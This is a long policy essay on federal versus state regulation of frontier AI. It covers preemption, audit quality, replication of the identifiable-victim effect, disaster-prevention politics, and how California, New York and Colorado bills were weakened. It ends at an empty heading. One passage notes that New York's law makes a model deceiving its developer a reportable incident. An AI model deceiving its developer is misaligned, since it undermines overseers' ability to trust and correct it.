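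Bullock has a different reason for wanting federal frontier rules. He thinks Washington will eventually have to do this work and will do it badly unless it starts learning now. His argument has five steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If so, governments may need to regulate it much more heavily than they do now.
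3. The federal government would have to do most of that, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and because nobody can realistically hand a complex national security project to a state.
4. An agency can't acquire this competence in days, or even months.
5. Congress should therefore begin building it as soon as possible.

Bullock thinks the administration's handling of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what happens otherwise. Officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. He objects that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the restrictions.

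The third step is the most important, and Bullock supports it with the example of audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", by auditors with "demonstrated competence". It doesn't explicitly let any agency write more detailed rules, and the AI company pays the auditor.

Suppose one audit firm spends three months examining a developer's safeguards and another signs off in two weeks. Both might satisfy the wording of Illinois's SB 315. The developer would rather hire the second, so the first has to become less demanding or lose clients. Bullock expects this competition to produce auditors who go along with developers, restrained only by the risk of being sued after a disaster. He doesn't blame the people who wrote the bill. He thinks Illinois can't run a complicated technical programme for companies based in other states.

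A federal licence could give auditors a stronger reason not to be lenient. Under the June draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have written rules on conflicts of interest, set minimum requirements for audits and decided when to revoke a licence. Developers would still have hired their own auditors, so auditors would still have faced pressure to be lenient, but one that gave in could have lost its licence and, with it, its whole business.

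Bullock makes a similar point about disclosure. For example, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its safety practices in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality standard for these documents. New York has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could use it very effectively against software companies in California.

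All this depends on the federal government using its powers. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but argues that a weakly enforced statute would still be there for officials who later took the risks more seriously. That is a good reason to create federal powers early, but not to remove state powers early, because states could then be barred from acting for some years while the federal regulator chose not to act.

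None of the five steps involves preemption. Congress could fund CAISI and license auditors without preempting SB 53. Bullock sees preemption as a concession needed to get federal rules through Congress, and he thought the June draft required too large a concession.

### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake". He objected that the bill turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made almost the same complaint to the Washington Examiner.

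California passed a deliberately light law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois built on it. Bullock says all three laws were meant as a foundation for later ones. The June draft then borrowed some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. If Congress copies a state's first attempt and forbids anything stricter, a rule that lawmakers expected to strengthen becomes the most that any state can require.

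This would matter less if Congress revised its laws quickly. Carson argued that for two decades state lawmakers had been the backstop on technology while Congress "stalled". A group of state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus made the point more sharply in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, a piece on the New York State Senate's website. They argued, correctly so far, that the alternative to state laws is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law" plus executive orders that come and go, rather than one coherent federal law.

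State legislators from 42 states opposed the June draft, according to MacKenzie in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they said the draft would freeze state laws "at a moment of rapid technological transformation". They also expected the industry to use a broad clause in court against laws that the clause's drafters never meant it to cover.

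Congress has a reason to wait before imposing a ceiling. If states start passing bad frontier laws, Congress can preempt them then, as Salib points out, but a state that has lost its power to regulate can't take it back. Preemption is also the main thing Congress can offer the industry in return for federal rules, and once companies have a permanent ceiling they have little reason to accept new duties. Bullock made this point about the 2025 moratorium.

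Many groups would therefore accept federal rules only as a minimum. A coalition letter that Check My Ads published in June 2026 asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it". The Center for American Progress (2025) wanted the floor to ban the most dangerous uses of AI. Weinberg would have the floor cover existential safety and national security, the subjects on which others most want a ceiling.

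Bullock's argument about audits points to a weakness in their position. A state may be free to go further but unable to do so well. If Illinois can't supervise the auditors it already requires, a stricter law there might only produce more paperwork.

### One-to-one preemption

Bullock's proposed compromise starts from the view that nobody can yet know how to divide AI regulation between the states and Washington. *AI Federalism* illustrates this with the history of electricity regulation. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, and in 1935 Congress put interstate wholesale sales under a federal agency and left local retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers.

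He concluded that Congress should preempt state law in small pieces, after deciding what to do about each subject. The scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy, perhaps close to "1:1". A bill with federal transparency rules and whistleblower protections for frontier developers could displace the corresponding sections of SB 53, but it shouldn't also displace state laws on self-driving cars. Congress could still leave a subject unregulated, provided it had considered the subject and deliberately decided to do so.

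One-to-one preemption differs from an ordinary political trade. Ball, for example, proposed a mandatory federal transparency regime in return for three years of preemption covering state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock liked how clearly Ball had defined most of these categories. But under that plan, people worried about discrimination would lose state protections in exchange for a federal rule about catastrophic risk.

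In July 2026 Bullock judged that the June draft would do more harm than good, although he thought its federal rules were the best anyone had proposed. He noted that some commentators read the draft's ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models as covering only the three frontier laws, but he doubted that a court would agree. If the ban were clearly that narrow, he thought most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral, and child safety groups might too.

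No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock compared it with similar phrases. It is narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. Courts would therefore probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of certain pork instead, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses".

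The same reasoning could catch a state law that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) argues that almost any rule on how an AI must behave fits this description, because developers' own safety frameworks rely mainly on training and treat filters as a weak last defence. Bullock's list of laws at risk is shorter. Besides AB 2013, he thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement for its AI Act and a Texas law that bans developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and that it might preempt many state laws on chatbots and children. The draft offered no matching federal rules for most of these.

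He was more concerned about laws that don't exist yet. As models improve, states will probably want to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that could not have passed in 2026, and the draft would have blocked those that regulated development. Even its three-year limit was longer than he liked. In 2025 he had suggested two years, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier.

The FRONTIER Act came much closer to one-to-one, since it limits preemption to three functions that the federal government would take over. Carson's organisation still called for changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

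One-to-one preemption addresses the complaint that Congress is taking too many subjects from the states, but Carson's complaint about the ceiling still applies in full to the subjects it still preempts. Under the July bill those are the frontier rules, which would then depend more than any other AI rules on Congress's willingness to update them. A short expiry date would help, but the July bill lacks one.

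### What evidence could settle

Three of the disagreements are about facts, and researchers could make progress on them.

| Disputed fact | Evidence to collect | Would favour one federal rule | Would favour state power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Washington would regulate frontier AI more competently | Federal and Illinois audits of the same developer; how often the federal licensing office refuses or revokes a licence | Federal auditors find serious problems that Illinois auditors missed | Both approve everyone, or the federal office never gets going |
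| How much differing state rules cost | Staff time and delayed releases under the three frontier laws; whether developers publish one framework for all states | Developers need separate processes, or hold models back | One set of documents satisfies every state |
| Whether Congress would update a ceiling | How often Congress has strengthened ceilings on other technologies, and how soon after new evidence | Regular revisions within a few years | Decades without revision |

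The first comparison is possible only if Illinois keeps its law. If Congress preempted state audits before they had run for a year or two, it would lose some of the best evidence about federal competence. The cost figures are also a problem because developers hold most of them and have a reason to exaggerate, though a legislature could ask for audited numbers.

Three states passed frontier AI laws between September 2025 and May 2026, while Congress passed none. The midterms might change that, but Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a presidential veto as an opening for a light law. If Congress passes one and bars states from setting stricter rules, a stricter replacement before 2029 looks unlikely.

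Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, so more data on audits won't resolve them. Two people can agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and disagree about whether to give up a likely medical advance to reduce that risk. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) cites uncertainty about AI as the reason Congress must act, while Londoño cites much the same uncertainty as a reason to hold back.

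They may also disagree about who has the right to decide. People who care most about national majorities will dislike California setting terms for an industry that serves everyone, while those who value state self-government will accept some inconsistency to preserve it, as the Texas Republican Chip Roy does when he calls preemption a "non-starter".

Support for state power doesn't always extend to frontier rules, however. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* opposes blanket preemption and argues that states should remain free to act until Congress has a comprehensive framework. But it also recommends that Congress consider narrow limits on bills that are modelled on California's and Colorado's and impose "doomer AI standards" on the rest of the nation. A coalition that includes Heritage could therefore defend state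 power in general but still give up California's SB 53.

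## Whether known victims move people more than numbers do

Someone has to want frontier safety rules enough to defend them, whichever government ends up responsible. The salience explanation predicts that few voters will, partly because an AI catastrophe has no known victims yet. This assumes that people do more for a particular person than for a statistic, a famous claim that has found little support in recent replications. Officials also have other reasons to neglect disaster prevention, according to research on how voters respond to it.

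### A named child and a statistical life

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968) that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will swamp the post office with small change for her. But if hospitals decline for lack of tax revenue and a few more people die as a result, he wrote, hardly anyone will give money.

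Schelling's girl is identifiable, but she is also young, ill and close to death, so the example doesn't show which of these facts moves people. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect of identification. In one experiment, people who had kept their money could share it with "victims" who had lost theirs. They knew each victim only by a number, and they gave more when the researchers had already drawn that number than when the draw was still to come. The researchers then raised money toward a house for a needy family, telling some people that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would do so later. People gave more if the charity had already chosen, even though nobody learned which family it was.

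Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported the best-known test in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics, such as that more than three million children in Malawi were affected by food shortages. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Half the participants first read a note explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In another experiment, with 159 people, some letters contained both Rokia's story and the statistics.

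| What people read | Average gift out of $5 |
|---|---|
| First experiment: Rokia | $2.83 |
| First experiment: statistics | $1.17 |
| First experiment: the note, then Rokia | $1.36 |
| First experiment: the note, then statistics | $1.26 |
| Second experiment: Rokia | $2.38 |
| Second experiment: statistics | $1.14 |
| Second experiment: Rokia and statistics together | $1.43 |

Rokia's letter raised more than twice as much as the statistics did. But the note halved donations to her and did not raise donations for the statistical victims. Adding the statistics to her letter reduced donations nearly as much. If these results hold, campaigners who follow one victim's story with a chart of the wider risk may reduce sympathy for the victim without increasing it for anyone else.

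The paper attributes the effect to sympathy, but its evidence for that is mixed. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia gave more than people who read the statistics, but they did not report significantly stronger feelings.

### The effect shrinks in later research

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found a very small average correlation, 0.05, between identifying a victim and helping. If we compared a random person who saw an identified victim with one who saw a statistical victim, the first would be more generous about 53% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The true correlation may be even lower, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

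According to Lee and Feeley, the effect was more reliable under some conditions, including a request for money and a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for it. Rokia's letter had all of these features, so it was close to the best possible case for producing the effect.

Even that case failed to replicate when Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the Rokia experiments in a preregistered study. FORRT's replication database entry, *Sympathy and callousness*, gives their estimate of the variation in donations explained by the victim's identity as zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.3%. Participants said what they would give but didn't donate real money, which might have weakened the effect.

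*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 Americans online. The original experiment found that people were especially willing to help a single victim with a name and a face. The new study found no difference between identified and unidentified single victims, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

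A victim's name may still matter sometimes, despite these failures. An online panel may react differently from students holding real dollar bills, and people may have grown used to charity letters with a child's photograph. But a theory of why Congress spares some state laws shouldn't rest on an effect this small and hard to reproduce.

### Why a donation is a poor guide to a vote

Someone who gives money to Rokia expects it to reach her, but the children a chatbot law would protect are unknown, like the family that the housing charity had not yet selected. Even a strong identifiable victim effect would therefore be weak evidence that people support the law, unless sympathy for the known victim extended to strangers who might be harmed later, which the donation experiments didn't test.

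A personal story can also weaken support for government action. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, describes experiments in which people watched television news about poverty. Viewers who saw a report on one poor person were more likely to blame the poor for their situation, while those who saw a report on poverty in general were more likely to blame society. A story about one teenager and a chatbot could likewise lead some viewers to blame the parents.

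Having someone to blame may matter more than having a victim to pity. Small and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more. This bears more directly on the salience explanation than the donation studies do, because that explanation depends on voters having someone to blame. But the experiment comes from the same line of research, so it too needs replication.

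### Relief wins votes, but only as a cheque

Natural disasters offer evidence from real elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential voting in nearly every American county from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness there in the three years before each election. Relief included payments for lost crops and grants to families, while preparedness included flood control, earthquake planning and training for emergency workers. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession.

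When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. That is roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though each dollar of it prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

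Voters apparently rewarded the president for money they received themselves, rather than for help to known victims. In a further test, Healy and Malhotra separated direct payments to individuals from collective relief, such as clearing debris. The direct payments won votes and the collective relief did not, although it too helped communities that a disaster had just hit.

Neither a chatbot law nor a frontier safety law sends anyone a cheque, so on this evidence voters would reward neither. The study therefore can't explain why legislators protect one more than the other.

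The findings are correlations, and presidents may have steered relief towards places where it would help them. Counties that had supported the president's party did receive more, although the study adjusted for past voting. It also tested whether voters overlooked preparedness because the benefits came too late, but projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones. The study did not measure news coverage, so it cannot rule out that voters had not heard about the projects.

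### Voters who say they prefer prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that researchers were wrong to infer from the election results that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted government also supported prevention.

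They then asked respondents about a hypothetical governor running for re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had not increased spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

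Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so although the referendums are consistent with the survey, they add little to it.

The survey and the county data can both be right. Every respondent in the survey knew what the governor had spent, whereas few voters hear about the flood that a new channel prevented. Voters may want prevention and still not reward the officials who provide it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the project is bipartisan, not wasteful and well explained. That should reassure officials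 who already want to spend on prevention, but it gives others little reason to start, especially when an industry is lobbying against the spending.

Other surveys suggest that people need convincing that prevention works. Bechtel and Mannino (*Ready When the Big One Comes?*, 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Among respondents who got no extra information, the median share for preparedness was 48%. People who had lived through a disaster didn't allocate more to preparedness, but people who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated about $5 million more.

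Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, found something similar in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates with different records on floods. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Hartmann concludes that voters are pessimistic about whether such policies will succeed.

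This problem is especially hard for frontier safety rules. An engineer can show how high the water rose behind a dam, but no one can identify a catastrophe that SB 53 prevented. The closest equivalent is probably an incident report about a failure that a company caught in time, so the reporting duty may have some political value beyond its use to regulators.

Legislators may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed state legislators and the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. But legislators typically think voters care more about relief, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief based on the study. If legislators make the same mistake about AI, they could give up frontier rules that voters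 would have supported.

### Why honest officials may underspend

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which officials neglect prevention even though voters are fully rational. Officials know more than voters about how likely a disaster is, and voters can't see which officials are corrupt, meaning that they profit personally from prevention spending whether or not it is needed. Voters can therefore take spending on prevention as a sign of corruption.

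In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 of every 100 officials are corrupt and always spend on prevention. The other 80 are honest and spend only when the danger is real, which is a quarter of the time. On average, 20 corrupt officials and 20 honest ones will spend, so an official who spends has a 50% chance of being corrupt, compared with 20% for a challenger picked at random. Voters who mainly want honest government should therefore vote for the challenger.

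Honest officials can foresee this, so they stop spending even when the danger is real. Only corrupt officials then spend, so voters are right to suspect anyone who spends. Voters may know they are getting too little protection, but they still re-elect officials who don't spend because they can't tell an honest spender from a corrupt one.

If this is the problem, preventing leaders from profiting should help. In *Who Do You Trust?*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023) tested the idea in a laboratory game with simulated disasters, and found that people prevented more disasters when institutions constrained their leaders. The players were students in groups of five who could earn real money, according to UConn Today. Hartmann, however, found no evidence that corruption explained voters' pessimism in Malawi.

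The model only partly fits frontier safety rules. Companies pay for most of the safety work themselves, so officials have fewer contracts to hand to friends. But people can suspect a different kind of private gain. Large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones, so they might support a rule in order to keep competitors out. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First's nonprofit arm makes that suspicion easier to raise, even if the rules are sound. Voters and legislators would need some way to tell a useful safety rule from a self-serving one, and few of them can judge the technical case themselves.

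### A 1% risk and a six-year term

Even if everyone trusted the officials, their short terms would discourage them from working to prevent rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a senator has about a 6% chance of seeing it during a six-year term (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059), and a House member has about a 2% chance during a two-year term.

If a rule halved the annual risk, the disaster would strike during about 30 of 1,000 Senate terms instead of about 59. Preventing a disaster in about 29 terms would be an enormous benefit if each one would have killed thousands of people. But about 941 terms would have been free of disaster even without the rule, so a senator whose term passed without one could not tell whether the rule had prevented it. In the roughly 30 terms when the disaster struck despite the rule, the senator who championed it would have to explain why it failed.

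A senator who trades the rule away also takes little political risk, and the companies that wanted the trade can thank her immediately. If voters would connect a disaster with her vote one time in four, she has about a 1.5% chance of being blamed during her term.

A senator's incentive to act grows with the risk. If the annual risk is 10%, the chance of a disaster during her six-year term is about 47%, and self-interest alone would give her a strong reason to act. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the annual risk from AI, so senators who believe it is high and rising should behave differently from those who think it is negligible, even if they care equally little about statistical victims.

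### Laws named after victims, and headlines about AI

Legislators often name laws after victims, presumably because they think it helps the laws pass. In July 1994 a neighbour murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. By the end of October the state had enacted Megan's Law, under which the authorities notify residents about convicted sex offenders living nearby. The U.S. House passed a federal version in 1996 by 418 votes to 0.

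The speed and the margin don't show that the victim's name made the difference. People remember named laws that passed more than named bills that failed. Sponsors may also attach a victim's name to a bill that is already popular. A better test would compare similar bills with and without a victim's name, or randomly vary whether legislators hear a family's story or a statistic before they take a position. The studies of donations and disasters don't make either comparison. Anderson and colleagues surveyed legislators, but about disaster spending rather than named victims.

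The most relevant experiments on AI are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. They showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about those risks without reducing concern about immediate harms.

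This supports the salience explanation's claim that people care more about harm that is already happening. It doesn't show that they need a known victim, because the immediate harms included biased AI systems, whose individual victims are rarely identifiable. Hoes and Gilardi also measured worry, and worried people may still vote based on other issues. A more direct experiment would describe the same AI law with either a named teenager or an estimated number of deaths, and either before or after an incident, then ask people whether they would vote against a senator who had traded the law away.

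## Whether the kind of harm or the cost to industry predicts which AI bills pass

Politicians' decisions on actual bills are more direct evidence of how they treat AI laws than experiments on donors and voters are. If the kind of harm matters most, bills that protect known victims should pass even when they are expensive for AI developers, and bills on catastrophic risk should struggle even when they are cheap. If cost matters most, cheap bills should pass and expensive ones should fail, whoever they protect.

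"Cost" here is a judgement based on the duties in each bill, because reliable figures on compliance costs are hard to find. Publishing a document costs a large company little, but letting outsiders inspect its work, holding back a model or guaranteeing how a chatbot will behave can cost far more.

### Deepfake laws that almost nobody opposed

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill, and its best-known supporter was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had spread fake nude pictures of her. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Three days later, the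 House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act passed just as easily, with unanimous votes in both chambers, and the governor signed it in March 2024. It covers people who imitate someone's voice or likeness and companies that distribute tools built mainly for that purpose. The clause on tools probably doesn't cover a company that sells a general chatbot.

Both laws protect identifiable people and require little of the companies that train AI models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act regulates the people who post images and the platforms that host them, and large platforms such as Meta supported it. Either the kind of harm or the light burden on industry could therefore explain why the two laws passed. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" protects many of the same people but makes the AI company responsible, and xAI sued to block it.

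### Two California chatbot bills on one governor's desk

California offers a better test because on October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill about children and chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064.

SB 243 requires chatbot operators to tell users they are talking to AI, to look for signs of suicidal thinking and direct users who show them to help, and to filter sexually explicit content for minors, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Large developers could do most of this by adjusting existing products. The law also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Senate passed it by 33 votes to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1.

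AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways, such as by encouraging self-harm. That standard is much harder to meet than a requirement to add a filter, because a company can't easily show that a language model will never say something dangerous to an unhappy teenager. Newsom warned in his veto message that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products.

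Legislators had already weakened both bills by then. Transformer reports that the version of AB 1064 Newsom vetoed lacked the safety audit in the original bill. Legislators had also removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 243, along with limits on the unpredictable rewards that some apps use to keep people coming back.

Both bills aimed to protect the same children, so the kind of harm can't explain why only one became law. The cost to industry can, though Newsom may have been sincere in his concern about access. AB 1064 would also have burdened teenagers who use chatbots for homework or company, and a governor could object to that even if he didn't care about developers.

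### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act is the closest equivalent in Congress to AB 1064. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. It would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, restrict companion chatbots for minors, and create criminal penalties for making sexually explicit chatbot content available to children. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. According to PYMNTS, the full Senate had not yet voted on it in June.

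A unanimous committee vote shows that senators don't want to oppose child safety in public. But voting yes commits them to little, because the bill can still fail without a floor vote. Congress also has options that would cost industry less. The CHATBOT Act would require parental controls, which the White House endorsed in its March framework. If Congress passes parental controls but not age verification, the outcome will resemble California's. If it passes the GUARD Act with its main duties intact, that will be a prominent case against the cost explanation.

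### When companies help to write the law

In September 2026, NPR reported that Google had helped draft chatbot laws. A law drafted this way can still be useful, because developers know more than legislators about which safeguards work, and a rule doesn't protect anyone if engineers can't follow it. But a company that helps write a law has a strong incentive to choose duties it already meets.

This makes votes a poor measure of success. A chatbot law that passes unanimously may force companies to change their products, or it may only require what they already do. Counting both as one law exaggerates how much protection children have gained compared with other groups. Companies have the most reason to offer a mild bill of their own instead of fighting when the cause is popular, as child safety is.

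Comparing a bill's first text with its last is more useful. A hypothetical bill might at first require an outside audit, ban designs that encourage dependence and create a right to sue, but end up requiring only a notice that users are talking to AI. Its sponsor can still announce a victory for children, and most voters will never see the first version.

Companies shape frontier laws in the same way. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, complained to City & State, a New York politics publication, that technology and venture capital firms were "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us".

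### Colorado's law against biased decisions

Colorado's AI Act concerned a harm that is already happening but whose individual victims are hard to identify. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026. xAI then sued, enforcement was paused, and the narrower replacement followed.

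Colorado legislators removed their law's central duty, to prevent discrimination, before anyone had to follow it. If politicians mainly cared about whether a harm was real and present, that law should have been more likely to survive intact than any frontier safety law, but it fared worse than all three that are now law.

The lack of visible victims probably hurt the law, but the law also had unusually many opponents because it put duties on businesses that used AI as well as those that built it. Employers, lenders, insurers, landlords and AI companies all had reason to want changes. A frontier law may impose stricter duties, but only on a handful of developers.

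So Colorado fits both explanations, but it complicates the one about cost. The total cost to industry may matter less than how many organisations have to pay it, since each has a local representative.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills, which concerned the same kind of disaster. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 a year later to the day.

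SB 1047 would have required much more. According to CSIS, it would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power. The computing companies would have had to check who their customers were. The bill's shutdown requirement would have covered copies and modified versions of a model. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

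Wiener had already made concessions in August 2024. He dropped a proposed state regulator and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. The Senate approved the final version by 30 votes to 9, but it did not become law.

Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then signed SB 53, most of whose duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to warn the legislature if smaller developers became a serious risk, but legislators cut that requirement.

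The gap that Newsom complained about in 2024 therefore remained in 2025, but the burden on developers was lighter. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and puts no duties on computing companies. Legislators added an outside audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The final bill mostly requires developers to publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it.

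The year between the veto and SB 53 may also have mattered. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 53 followed much of that advice, so Newsom could say, perhaps rightly, that he was acting on evidence he had lacked in 2024.

### What New York took out of the RAISE Act

New York's bill lost different requirements at different stages, as its printed versions show. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), published in March, required a yearly outside audit, protected whistleblowers and banned developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

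The New York State Senate's second version of the bill, from early June, still included the audit and the whistleblower section. The third version, which Plural's legislative tracking page *S 6953* dates to June 9, omitted them. Both houses passed that version three days later.

The printed bills show that the sponsors gave up the audit provision before the vote, which was well before Governor Kathy Hochul began negotiating with them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, instead says that New York passed the provision and then lost it in months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Industry pressure may still have been the reason the sponsors gave it up, and CSIS writes that the audit had met fierce opposition.

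In the autumn, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the bill in December after they agreed to a rewrite, and the rewritten version became law in March 2026.

The fines in the table are for a developer that has spent $1 billion on computing to train its frontier models. That amount affects only the fine in the first version, which set it as a share of that spending.

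| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which developers it covers | Those that spend heavily on computing | Those that spend heavily on computing | Mostly those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows a higher risk of critical harm | Reportable if the theft shows a higher risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone is killed or injured |
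| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | No express provision |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $50 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $150 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Much of the coverage focused on the 72-hour reporting deadline. Hochul had first offered California's 15 days, but the sponsors kept the 72 hours, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explains. The final text also narrowed what counts as an incident, which may matter more than the deadline.

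Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a model that could help to design a pathogen. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as passed in June, the developer would have had to tell the state within three days. Under the final text, the developer has to report the theft itself only if it leads to death or injury, so the regulator would get the report quickly after that harm but might not learn of the theft until after an attack.

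The final law still covers one important kind of near miss, a model deceiving its developer, on the same conditions as the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors also gained provisions their June bill lacked. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office to run the law, lets it write regulations and charges large developers for the cost. Those developers must normally send the office a summary of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally every three months. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50.

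Gounardes still called it the strongest such law in the country. His office's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presented the signing as a win over millions of dollars in industry lobbying. His claim about the law's strength was fair in December 2025, but the state had given up its power to keep an unsafe model off the market, the only provision that could have stopped a developer from doing something profitable.

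### How Illinois kept its audit

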